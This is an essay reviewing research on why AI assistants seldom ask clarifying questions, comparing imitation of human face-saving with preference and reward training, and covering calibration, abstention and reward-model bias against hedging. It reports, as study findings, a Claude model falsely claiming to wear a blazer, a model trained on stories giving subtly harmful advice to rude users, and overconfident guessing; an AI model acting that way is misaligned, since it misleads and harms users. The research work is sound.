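*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes a strong case that models can pick up human traits from text. It proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, such as real people, fictional people and robots, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. If this is right, it makes sense to ask whether the Assistant minds looking ignorant.

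Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite is behavior that no developer would want to reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and it seemed to reason worse when it did. A Claude model running vending machines promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. The researchers think the models were drawing on human characters in these cases. If a model can pick up panic this way, it could also pick up a fear of looking foolish.

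There is also evidence from inside the models. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 saved versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, from different points in pretraining. Directions for traits such as "evil" emerged early and remained stable, so a model can represent human traits before any preference training starts.

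Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They also warn that the parts of a model that researchers can interpret may be the parts most likely to come from human text, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. A bigger problem is that the account gives no reason to expect guessing rather than asking. Good doctors, lawyers and architects ask a lot of questions before they start work, so a character close to a helpful professional should ask too, unless the text is mostly about professionals who hide what they don't know.

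The assistant may not be a single character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and warns that the result could be a patchwork. Such an assistant might learn its manners from a customer service agent and its way of answering factual questions from an encyclopedia. It could then be polite, sound confident and rarely ask clarifying questions, even though it hadn't copied anyone's fear of losing face.

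The experiment closest to the face-saving explanation is in *Story Imprinting* (2026), which trained models on short stories about human characters and tested whether the assistant picked up the characters' traits in ordinary chats. In one experiment, a helpful character gives good advice about spreadsheets and never says how they feel about the work, but the narration suggests they dislike it through body language, such as pausing mid-keystroke. Two other models checked the stories and removed any that stated the preference openly. After training on 4,000 of these stories, the model Kimi K2.6 was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when given a choice.

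Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and never did so with a polite one. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. So a small share of the training text was enough to teach the model a reaction to a social slight.

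The researchers also found that assistants took on traits more readily from characters who resembled them. They copied helpful characters more than dismissive ones, and characters from elite universities more than those from less prestigious ones. A respected expert may lose more face by admitting confusion than a beginner would. If the experts in novels and memoirs often hide their ignorance, the assistant might be especially likely to learn the habit from them.

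These experiments show that a model can learn an unspoken feeling from text, but they don't show that any model has learned this one. They used concentrated batches of stories, each built around a single trait, and models that had already been through post-training. Ordinary pretraining text mixes characters who stay silent out of embarrassment with detectives and good teachers who ask questions as part of their work. Researchers could use the same method to test the face-saving explanation directly, by writing stories in which an expert asks a client a question, keeping the dialogue fixed, and varying only whether the narration shows the expert to be ashamed or at ease. If assistants trained on the two sets of stories asked questions at different rates, that would show that shame in the narration can affect asking.

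### Are models as confident as the people they learned from?

If models simply copied people, they should be about as overconfident as people are. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave newly generated yes-or-no reasoning questions to five models and to people recruited online, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People got 66% right and thought they had got 70% right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people but far more overconfident. The five models overestimated their accuracy by between 20% (OpenAI's o1) and 60% (GPT-3.5).

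The gap varied with confidence. When people said they were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time, about as overconfident as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 at the same confidence. But people knew much better when to doubt themselves. They gave nearly 35% of their answers with 50% confidence, and slightly more than half of those were right. For each 10-point drop in confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points, while that of GPT-4o and o1 fell by about 25.

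Plain copying of people doesn't predict this. Copying what people publish might predict some of it, because the survey made everyone answer, while people who are unsure can stay silent on the web. If people posted only the answers they were completely sure of, the text would sound certain and be right about 81% of the time. The best models in the test were similarly overconfident when they were completely sure. But selective posting can't easily explain why the models got worse as their confidence fell. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model is poor at recognizing what its training left out, whereas a person who sees the name of a Roman emperor may remember that they know little Roman history. Post-training could also have contributed, and this comparison can't separate its effects from those of pretraining.

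*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with earlier results on people. Both people and models tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty. When GPT-4o answered a question and stated its confidence together, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.9 points on high school biology and 43.4 points on expert physics. When the researchers asked it to estimate its score without answering the questions, the gap on expert physics fell to 21.1 points, so some of the overconfidence depended on how the researchers asked for the estimate.

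Their other result fits the imitation explanation better. The models expressed more confidence when playing an expert and less when playing a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence that models copy how confident an expert is supposed to sound, but a model can sound confident and still ask questions.

### Made-up facts that need neither reward nor face

Kalai and colleagues identify another way pretraining can lead to confident guesses. They show that a pretrained model will invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors and often includes "I don't know". The cause is the statistics of rare facts, so this would happen even without grading or human reluctance to admit ignorance.

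The theorem concerns questions that have one correct answer and no pattern that would let anyone work it out, such as people's birthdays. Each time a question appears in the training text, the text either gives the right answer or abstains. Suppose there are N training examples, and let s be the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. Let E be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

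s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text, in one specific sense. Pretraining tends to make it small. With 100 million examples and s at 20%, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. The model must therefore get at least about 18% minus δ of these questions wrong.

This is because the number of facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how many never appear. The mathematician Alan Turing used this idea to estimate the probability of things a sample has missed. A model has no information about a birthday that never appeared in its training text, but it has learned that a date often follows "was born on". To match the text, it has to produce dates for these unseen birthdays too, and nearly all of them will be wrong. It could avoid every error by always writing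 "I don't know", but then it would predict the text badly, which would make δ large. Facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, don't cause this problem.

The theorem applies to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Later training can teach it to abstain, although it then matches its pretraining text less closely. The theorem therefore explains where some guesses start, but not why they remain after post-training.

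It also barely addresses unclear requests, since it assumes that every question has a single right answer. In practice, not knowing a fact and not understanding a request can look the same. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, each invented a different phrase. They write that a reliable human assistant would have said "I don't know" or asked for more context. Asking could help with an abbreviation, because the user may remember where they saw it, but not with a stranger's birthday, which the user doesn't know either.

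## At which stage of training do models stop asking?

The most direct way to test the two explanations is to save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different points in its training and give each copy the same conversations. If models copy their reluctance to ask from people's writing, base models should already ask rarely. If rewards cause it, base models should ask more often, and the rate should fall during post-training.

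A drop in clarifying questions during supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the model is then imitating example replies, often written by other models. It could learn from these replies to answer every request without asking, even if its pretraining text was full of questions. Only a drop during preference training or reinforcement learning points directly to reward as the cause.

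### People and chat models in the same conversations

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study. The researchers took 100 written conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, one-to-one English lessons, and chats in which one person tries to persuade another to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message, so that every human message had a model counterpart.

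GPT-4 then sorted the messages. The researchers separated clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant, from follow-up questions, which ask for more about it. As a rough test, they suggest putting "OK" in front of the question. "OK. Do you mean your boss?" sounds odd, so it is a clarifying question, while "OK. How long has this been going on?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up. This makes the clarifying category narrow. A question that asks for information the helper needs, such as how long a problem has lasted, would usually count as a follow-up, so both rates are relevant.

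The table gives the percentage of messages that contained each kind of question.

| Conversations | People clarified | GPT-3.5 clarified | People followed up | GPT-3.5 followed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05 | 0.00 | 27.87 | 10.78 |
| English lessons | 3.77 | 0.57 | 12.04 | 11.56 |
| Persuasion | 0.28 | 0.00 | 8.18 | 1.66 |

In one English lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher checks what she means: "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 congratulated her and moved on. In the support chats, people asked a clarifying question about once in 33 messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. The gap varied by setting, though. People trying to persuade someone hardly ever asked clarifying questions either, and in the English lessons GPT-3.5 asked about as many follow-up questions as the teachers did.

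A model could match people's rate and still ask at the wrong moments, so the researchers also measured whether the model and the person asked in the same places. Simply counting matches would be misleading. If two speakers each clarify 3% of the time at random, they will match on about 94% of messages, nearly always because neither asked. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

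κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement scores here are multiplied by 100, so 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement. On this scale, GPT-3.5's agreement with people on clarifying questions was 0 in the support and persuasion chats and 0.36 in the lessons. For comparison, when two people who worked as therapists or counselors each wrote the next message for the same 50 support chats, their agreement on clarifying questions was 48.45, although this figure rests on only four such questions.

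### Fine-tuning compared with preference training

To find out where the gap came from, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open base model, in two stages and saved ten checkpoints in each. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of conversations written by ChatGPT. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO) on UltraFeedback, a collection of better and worse replies. DPO makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. They tested every checkpoint on the support chats.

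Agreement with people showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning but fell as preference training went on. The correlation between the amount of preference training and agreement was −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.70 for follow-ups, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line decline. This is the best-known evidence for the incentive explanation. A plausible cause of the decline is that questions were less common in the replies that UltraFeedback marks as better.

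But the model asked clarifying questions slightly more often after preference training. Its rate rose from 0.47% to 0.93% of messages while its agreement with people fell, so it was asking at moments when people didn't. The support chats contain at most about 1,100 supporter messages, so the rise is from at most about five questions to at most about ten. Follow-up questions are firmer evidence that preference training reduces asking, because they are more common and fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%.

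The fine-tuned model's rate was also far below people's before preference training began (0.47% against 3.05%), so preference training can't have caused that shortfall. We can't tell whether fine-tuning did, because Shaikh and colleagues don't give a rate for Mistral's base model, and a fall early in fine-tuning could have happened before the first checkpoint. Mistral may have copied the habit from ChatGPT, which wrote the example conversations and never asked for clarification in the support chats in the researchers' own test. ChatGPT had already been through preference training, so reward would then be the original cause, even though Mistral had only imitated.

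The researchers began preference training from the fine-tuned checkpoint that agreed best with people, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison less reliable. When scores are noisy, the best of ten is partly due to luck, so we should expect the next score to be lower whatever the training does. But that would cause a single drop at the start, so it doesn't easily explain a decline that continued across ten checkpoints.

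An appendix to the study covers a second set of models, including the base version. Other researchers had trained Llama 7B on ratings and conversations from real people, using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. The rates below are percentages of messages in the support chats.

| Version of Llama 7B | Clarified | Agreement on clarifying | Followed up | Agreement on follow-ups |
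|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.01 | 14.47 | 15.59 | 18.23 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.24 | 14.44 | 15.21 | 19.12 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 2.11 | 5.19 | 11.21 | 12.13 |
| After fine-tuning and PPO | 2.58 | 6.52 | 12.12 | 13.24 |
| People | 3.05 | 48.45 | 27.87 | 36.41 |

The base model asked for clarification almost exactly as often as people did, which makes it hard to argue that pretraining leaves models unwilling to ask in general. The result fits the version of the imitation explanation in which a model asks questions about as often as they appear in the kind of text it is continuing, since support chats contain questions. But the base model matched people poorly on when to ask, with an agreement of 14.

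Preference training cut the model's agreement with humans on when to ask clarifying questions by more than half. It also cut the rate of follow-up questions, by about 20% with PPO and 26% with DPO. It had little effect on how often the model clarified, and the PPO version clarified more than the fine-tuned one. The differences in that rate among the four versions are all smaller than the 1.2-point margin of error on the human rate. Together, the Llama and Mistral results support the claim that preference training made the models' questions less well timed and reduced follow-up questions, the more common kind. They don't show that it stops models from clarifying.

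### Base and tuned models on Reddit

Support chats are a special setting, but *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?* (Jung, Mun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ordinary posts. The researchers collected 3,564 posts and 38,205 comments from r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit community where people ask whatever they like. Half of the posts had received several comments containing questions, and half had received none. The researchers had models reply to the posts, then used OpenAI's o3 to find the questions in the Reddit comments and the models' replies and sort them by purpose.

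People used questions to ask for information, check that they had understood, make suggestions, challenge what the poster had said and make rhetorical points. The finished models had a narrower range. GPT-4o and OLMo 2 asked far fewer questions than people, while Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 mostly asked for information or asked rhetorical questions. All six rarely asked the poster to confirm or repeat something and almost never challenged the poster. The mix of question types differed significantly from people's in every model except OLMo 2.

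People's requests for information were usually short and stood alone, sometimes just "why", while models often put theirs inside or at the end of a longer reply, in forms such as "Would you like to know more about…?" A question like that comes after the model has answered, so the reply to it can't change how the model read the post. A model can therefore make many requests for information without asking many clarifying questions.

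Jung and colleagues also compared versions of three model families from different stages of training. In OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, the base models scored higher than their tuned versions on requests for information and for confirmation. In Llama 4, the tuned version scored higher. The incentive explanation predicts the pattern in OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, but not in Llama 4. Post-training may have taught Llama 4 to end its replies with offers to say more, which would raise its score without making it more likely to check what a user meant.

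A version of OLMo 2 that had been through only supervised fine-tuning already scored below the base model. At least part of the fall therefore came while the model was learning to copy examples, before preference training.

The scores count each question as 1/n, where n is the number of questions in the reply, so that a reply full of questions doesn't dominate the average. A reply whose only question asks for information adds 1 to that category, but it would add only 0.2 if it also contained four rhetorical questions. A model can therefore score lower on requests for information just by adding questions of other kinds. This may account for part of Qwen 3's fall, since its tuned version produced more rhetorical questions and suggestions than the base model. It is a less likely explanation for OLMo 2, whose tuned versions produced fewer suggestions and about as many rhetorical questions.

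Jung and colleagues also told the finished models to write like human Reddit users, which might have brought back a habit of asking learned from people if post-training had merely covered it up. Instead, the models produced more rhetorical questions than people do, such as "Who wouldn't want to be able to do that?", and more questions that invite agreement. The mix of questions moved further from people's for most models, but slightly closer for o3 and OLMo 2. The models seem to have exaggerated Reddit users' style without recovering their reasons for asking. This doesn't tell us whether post-training removed the human pattern or the models never learned it well.

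### When a request leaves out a fact

Unlike these two studies, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used requests that researchers had made incomplete on purpose, along with several other kinds of question that a model shouldn't answer outright. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model that asks for the weight counts as abstaining, but so does one that says "I don't know" or expresses doubt. The results therefore show how often models held back from a definite answer, not how often they asked.

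The researchers compared the base model of Llama 3.1 8B with three checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open assistant built on it. The checkpoints were saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On most kinds of question, the model got better at abstaining over the first two stages. But on questions with missing facts, such as the one about the dog, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then reduced abstention more generally. Results for the 70B version were consistent with these.

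A request with missing facts is much like an underspecified one, and the sharp fall came at a training stage that used no reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example replies covered too few requests of this kind.

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach models to ask. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on conversations that included clarifying questions. Afterwards, the Llama model chose correctly between asking and answering on 68% of ambiguous turns and the Qwen model on 71%. Their accuracy on clear turns fell by only one or two percentage points. Whether this stage discourages asking depends largely on which examples developers include.

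The later fall, during reinforcement learning, fits the incentive explanation. It also agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that training a model on ordinary maths problems made it decline fewer unanswerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

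This habit may also come from rewards, though not from the two models' own. Both learned by copying solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. If rewards taught R1 to always commit to an answer, the two smaller models picked this up by imitation. Mistral may have learned to guess from ChatGPT's conversations in the same way. Comparing the training stages of a single model can therefore show how that model learned to guess, but the original cause may lie in another model's training.

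### Does reward make models too confident to ask?

Experiments on confidence distinguish the effects of imitation from those of reward more clearly. They measure calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 80% confident in each of a group of answers is well calibrated if 80% of them are correct.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven tasks, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO and one with reinforcement learning. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten equal groups by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and accuracy. The gap was 16.3 percentage points before training. Supervised fine-tuning cut it to 3.4 points, DPO to 11.7 and reinforcement learning to 13.5.

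One explanation is that the two methods optimize for different things. Supervised fine-tuning favors a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. Reinforcement learning favors a model that puts nearly all its probability on whatever earns the most reward, even if the advantage is slight.

The same reasoning can apply to asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of requests of a certain kind are clear enough to answer and 40% need a question, and that the model can't tell which are which. A model that copies good examples will answer 60% of the time and ask 40% of the time. If each correct choice earns 1 point, copying the examples earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while always answering earns 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards never asking, even though a good question earns as much as a good answer. Developers usually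 limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point, which weakens the effect, but training could still turn a moderate preference for answers into an almost complete absence of questions.

Xie and colleagues' starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and both reward-based methods left it a little better calibrated. This experiment therefore doesn't quite support their claim that reward training makes calibration worse. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the model's existing poor calibration, and the other methods mostly did not. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning improved calibration, while reinforcement learning left the model about as overconfident as it had been at the start.

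*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) provides better evidence that the preference stage adds overconfidence. It compared the released checkpoints of four open models before and after preference training, which followed supervised fine-tuning. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four, by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. But after preference training, the same models also scored better on a test that penalized wrong answers and let them abstain. Their decisions about when to answer improved even as they became more overconfident, so we can't assume that a more overconfident model asks less.

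Poor calibration could still make it harder for a model to ask good questions. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in its answer fell below a chosen level. Raising that level from 10% to 90% increased the original model's lookups only from 25% of questions to 31%, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 100%. With the fine-tuned model, lookups rose from 2% to 84%. A developer who told the original model to ask the user whenever it was less than 70% sure would have the same problem.

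### Does post-training make models more like people?

If models guess because they imitate people, we might expect the most human-like version of a model to be the most reluctant to ask. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well base and tuned models predicted what people did in psychology experiments, using about 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants. The base model predicted people better than its tuned version in almost every comparison.

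The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for those tuned to reason. But among Alibaba's Qwen models, the difference for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models kept getting better at predicting people, while post-training moved the finished models further from human behavior.

This makes it less likely that finished models guess mainly because they resemble people. It doesn't rule out imitation, because a model can become less human overall and still keep one human habit, and the study doesn't examine clarifying questions. It also fits the Llama 7B results, where the base model asked clarifying questions as often as people did and preference training made the timing of those questions less human.

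### Why base models are hard to compare

All of these comparisons depend on the base model and the tuned model doing the same task, which they often don't. Developers train chat models with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins, and a base model may never have seen them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish from prompts in this format. The researchers had to give it plain text instead, so any difference from the tuned model could have come from the prompt format as well as the training.

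One solution is to test the tuned model with and without the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) did this for calibration in six models. When base and tuned models got the same plain prompt, the tuned models' calibration error was 13.1 percentage points higher on average. Adding the chat format increased it by another 2.7 points, so most of the increase came from the training. This design would work just as well for clarifying questions, where the format might have a larger effect because it puts the model in the role of an assistant with someone waiting for an answer.

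Jung and colleagues' simplest prompt consisted of a post's title and text. Without the chat format, a base model may continue the post instead of replying to it, and posts in r/NoStupidQuestions are full of requests for information. Some of the questions credited to OLMo 2's and Qwen 3's base models could therefore be part of a continued post, not a reply to it, which would exaggerate the fall in question-asking during post-training.

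The support chats mostly avoid this problem because the history shows whose turn it is. But the history also includes the human supporter's earlier questions, and base models are good at continuing patterns, so these examples may partly explain Llama 7B's human-like rate. The comparison between versions is still informative, because the tuned models saw the same examples and followed up less. At the start of a conversation, though, the base model might ask less, with no earlier questions to continue from.

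AbstentionBench has a different weakness. It defines abstaining to include any reply that doesn't directly answer the question, so a base model could meet the definition by wandering off topic, even if the missing information had no effect on its reply. The grading model's labels matched human labels 88% of the time, but the researchers checked it on replies from finished assistants, which rarely ramble. Part of the sharp drop in abstention during supervised fine-tuning could therefore come from Tülu 3 learning to stick to the question.

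Newer base models pose a further problem because their pretraining text may already contain conversations with assistants. ChatGPT's replies have been accumulating on the web since late 2022, and some developers add such material deliberately. Alibaba, for example, included instructions and responses in Qwen2's pretraining data and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. If a base model trained on this material rarely asks, it may be copying other assistants rather than people, and those assistants may have learned from rewards not to ask. The comparison would then understate the importance of post-training.

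Llama 7B is more useful here than the newer models because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out. Llama 7B is also the base model that asked for clarification as often as people did. OLMo 2 is newer, but its developers have published its pretraining data, so researchers could count the assistant conversations in it.

The choice of requests also matters. People ask a lot in support chats and Reddit threads, so a base model that copies them should too. The short factual questions in Su and Cardie's test look more like quizzes and reference pages. A fairer test would give those questions to every checkpoint of a model whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT. Each question would follow the same few sample conversations and be tested with the chat format both on and off. If the base model asked as rarely as the finished one, rewards wouldn't be needed to explain the habit on questions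 of that kind. If it asked much more often, the checkpoint where the rate fell would show which stage of training caused the drop.

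## What if the reward itself carries human attitudes to questions?

Finding the training stage at which a model stops asking questions wouldn't settle whether the habit came from people. Suppose raters give low scores to replies that ask questions because they think an expert shouldn't need to ask. Preference training would then make questions rarer, and the checkpoint experiments would correctly point to reward as the cause. But the reward would reflect a human attitude, which a model could learn even if its pretraining text was full of questions.

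People may also reward writing that differs from their own. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), speakers hedge, or soften statements with words like "might", to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to protect their credibility in case they are wrong. A model that copied these speakers would hedge a lot. But if readers give hedged replies low ratings, training on those ratings would discourage the model from hedging.

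### A bias against doubt

The best-known evidence that raters' attitudes reach models concerns expressed doubt, not clarifying questions. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" and confident phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". In 2023 they gave multiple-choice questions to three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had preference training. They also compared Llama 2 base models with the chat versions. The base models and the fine-tuned GPT-3 used more hedges than confident phrases, while the preference-trained models used more confident phrases than hedges.

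To see what a reward model would encourage, the researchers had an open one from the OpenAssistant project score replies to questions like "What is the capital of X?", using common phrases from the earlier test. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident phrases 0.82 and hedges −1.86. With these averages, the usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices gives a 99.7% chance that a rater would pick the plain statement over the hedged one, and a 96% chance that they would pick it over the confident one.

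The ratings behind this reward model showed a much weaker preference. Across its four training datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the raters were mildly penalizing doubt rather than rewarding certainty. When raters compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often.

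The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' preference, but the two tests also differ. The replies about capitals were nearly identical apart from the phrase, while the texts in the datasets differed in many ways that could outweigh a hedge. Zhou and colleagues attribute the bias to human annotators, but some of the preferences may not come from people, since one of the four datasets is called Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise.

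### Do newer reward models still penalize doubt?

A fairer test changes only how confident a reply sounds. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line to each reply stating either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one, even when the reply was bad. When the researchers gave the worse of two replies the high score and the better one the low score, the reward models picked the worse reply much more often than before.

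Leng and colleagues also showed that this bias affects the model being trained. They adjusted a reward model to favor high confidence only on good replies, then used it to train Llama 3 8B. Compared with standard training, this reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points on school maths problems and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. A control run with the same kinds of prompts but the original reward model was worse calibrated, so the change in the reward model mattered.

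Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The researchers measured how often each model scored a right answer above a wrong one, then added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer and measured again. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. The last column gives the loss after the researchers removed the signal for hedging from the model's internal activity. A negative number means that hedging raised accuracy.

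| Reward model | Loss from hedging the right answer | Loss after removing the hedging signal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The newer models lost more than twice as much accuracy as the old one. The researchers found the hedging signal by comparing each model's average internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers. Removing this difference left average accuracy on a general test of reward models unchanged at 70.1%. The reward models were therefore penalizing hedged wording, though they could judge quality just as well without that penalty.

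The penalty for admitting doubt varies by subject. When both answers were wrong, the better choice was the one that admitted doubt. Skywork-Llama 8B chose it 0.7% of the time on maths problems, while AllenAI-Llama 8B chose it 62.6% of the time on one set of factual questions. Fein and colleagues didn't train any chat models with these reward models, so they don't show how much of the bias a finished assistant would pick up.

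None of these results concern clarifying questions, which don't have to express doubt. A reward model could penalize "I'm not sure" and still give "Which film do you mean?" a good score.

### How raters score replies that ask

Shaikh and colleagues looked for questions in UltraFeedback, the data they used for Mistral's preference training. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. With so many replies, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Training on these pairs could teach a model that replies with questions tend to be worse.

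The count includes every kind of question, so rhetorical questions and offers to say more count as much as requests for missing information. It also doesn't show that the questions caused the low ratings. Weaker replies might contain both more questions and more mistakes, in which case raters who ignored the questions would produce the same pattern.

A language model rather than a person rated the replies in UltraFeedback, but the ratings may still reflect human attitudes. The model had learned from human text and may have picked up people's ideas of what a competent reply looks like. If it had also been through preference training, it may have learned from human ratings too. Those attitudes could then pass to Mistral through the model's ratings.

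But a model that rates replies also follows instructions, which can set a different standard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reproduces the instructions for the AI judge in Arena-Hard, a test that compares assistants' replies. If a request is ambiguous, the judge should treat asking for clarification as "more helpful and appropriate" than answering based on assumptions. The judge may not comply, but a model's low rating for a clarifying question could reflect what a developer wrote in the instructions, or left out, as well as what the model learned from people.

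The closest evidence from human raters comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues' *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026). They used a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two replies in a pair, had a language model describe each difference in words, and measured which differences predicted the raters' choices. They left out requests with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, and controlled for length.

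One of the datasets was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human ratings. In it, giving direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions raised a reply's predicted chance of being preferred by 7 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered it by 14 points. HH-RLHF was also part of the data used to train the preference-trained Llama 7B models in Shaikh and colleagues' study, so these ratings may be part of why those models asked fewer follow-up questions.

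Movva and colleagues caution that their results are correlations, so people may have chosen the direct replies for some other quality that tends to come with directness. The differences they found also predict choices in HH-RLHF fairly poorly, with about 30% of a full reward model's improvement over chance. Still, a model can learn to copy the features of preferred replies whatever the raters' reasons were. The researchers warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF might learn to avoid all uncertainty when the raters only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

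Human raters differ in how they respond to doubt. On Reddit, a definitive answer without qualifications raised the predicted chance that a response would be preferred by 8 percentage points, but in PRISM, a dataset that includes many conversations about controversial topics, asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points. In a third dataset, making the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances had no significant effect. What a model learns about doubt therefore depends on whose ratings a developer uses and what the conversations are about.

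### How a slight preference could become a strong habit

Training can amplify a 7-point difference, so even a gap this small could help explain why models rarely ask. Suppose that when an answer and a question are equally good, raters choose the answer 53.5% of the time and the question 46.5%. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the answer higher by ln(0.535/0.465), or about 0.14.

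Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the starting model. The best balance between reward and penalty comes from multiplying the starting model's probability of each reply by e^(score/β), then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.14 in favor of answering divides the odds of asking rather than answering by e^1.4, or about 4. A model that originally asked 10% of the time would then ask about 2.7% of the time. If raters chose the answer 60% of the time, the rate would fall to about 0.2%.

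These numbers describe the end point of ideal training, which real training may not reach. Llama 7B's follow-up questions fell by only about a fifth to a quarter, and its clarifying questions hardly changed. The calculation also assumes that raters dislike questions equally on every request, though they may welcome questions when a request is unclear. Still, it means that questions could almost disappear even if raters disliked them only mildly.

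### Why would a rater mark down a question?

A rater may think less of an assistant that asks a question, just as people fear others will think less of them for asking. The rating would then reflect a human attitude about competence. But a rater without that attitude could give the same low score, because a question helps only after the user has replied.

In standard preference training, annotators see the conversation so far and rank candidates for the assistant's next message. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this makes it hard to judge what a question would achieve, and can lead annotators to prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a clarifying question, which is incomplete by design. They propose that annotators answer the assistant's question, see its next reply and only then decide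 which option was better.

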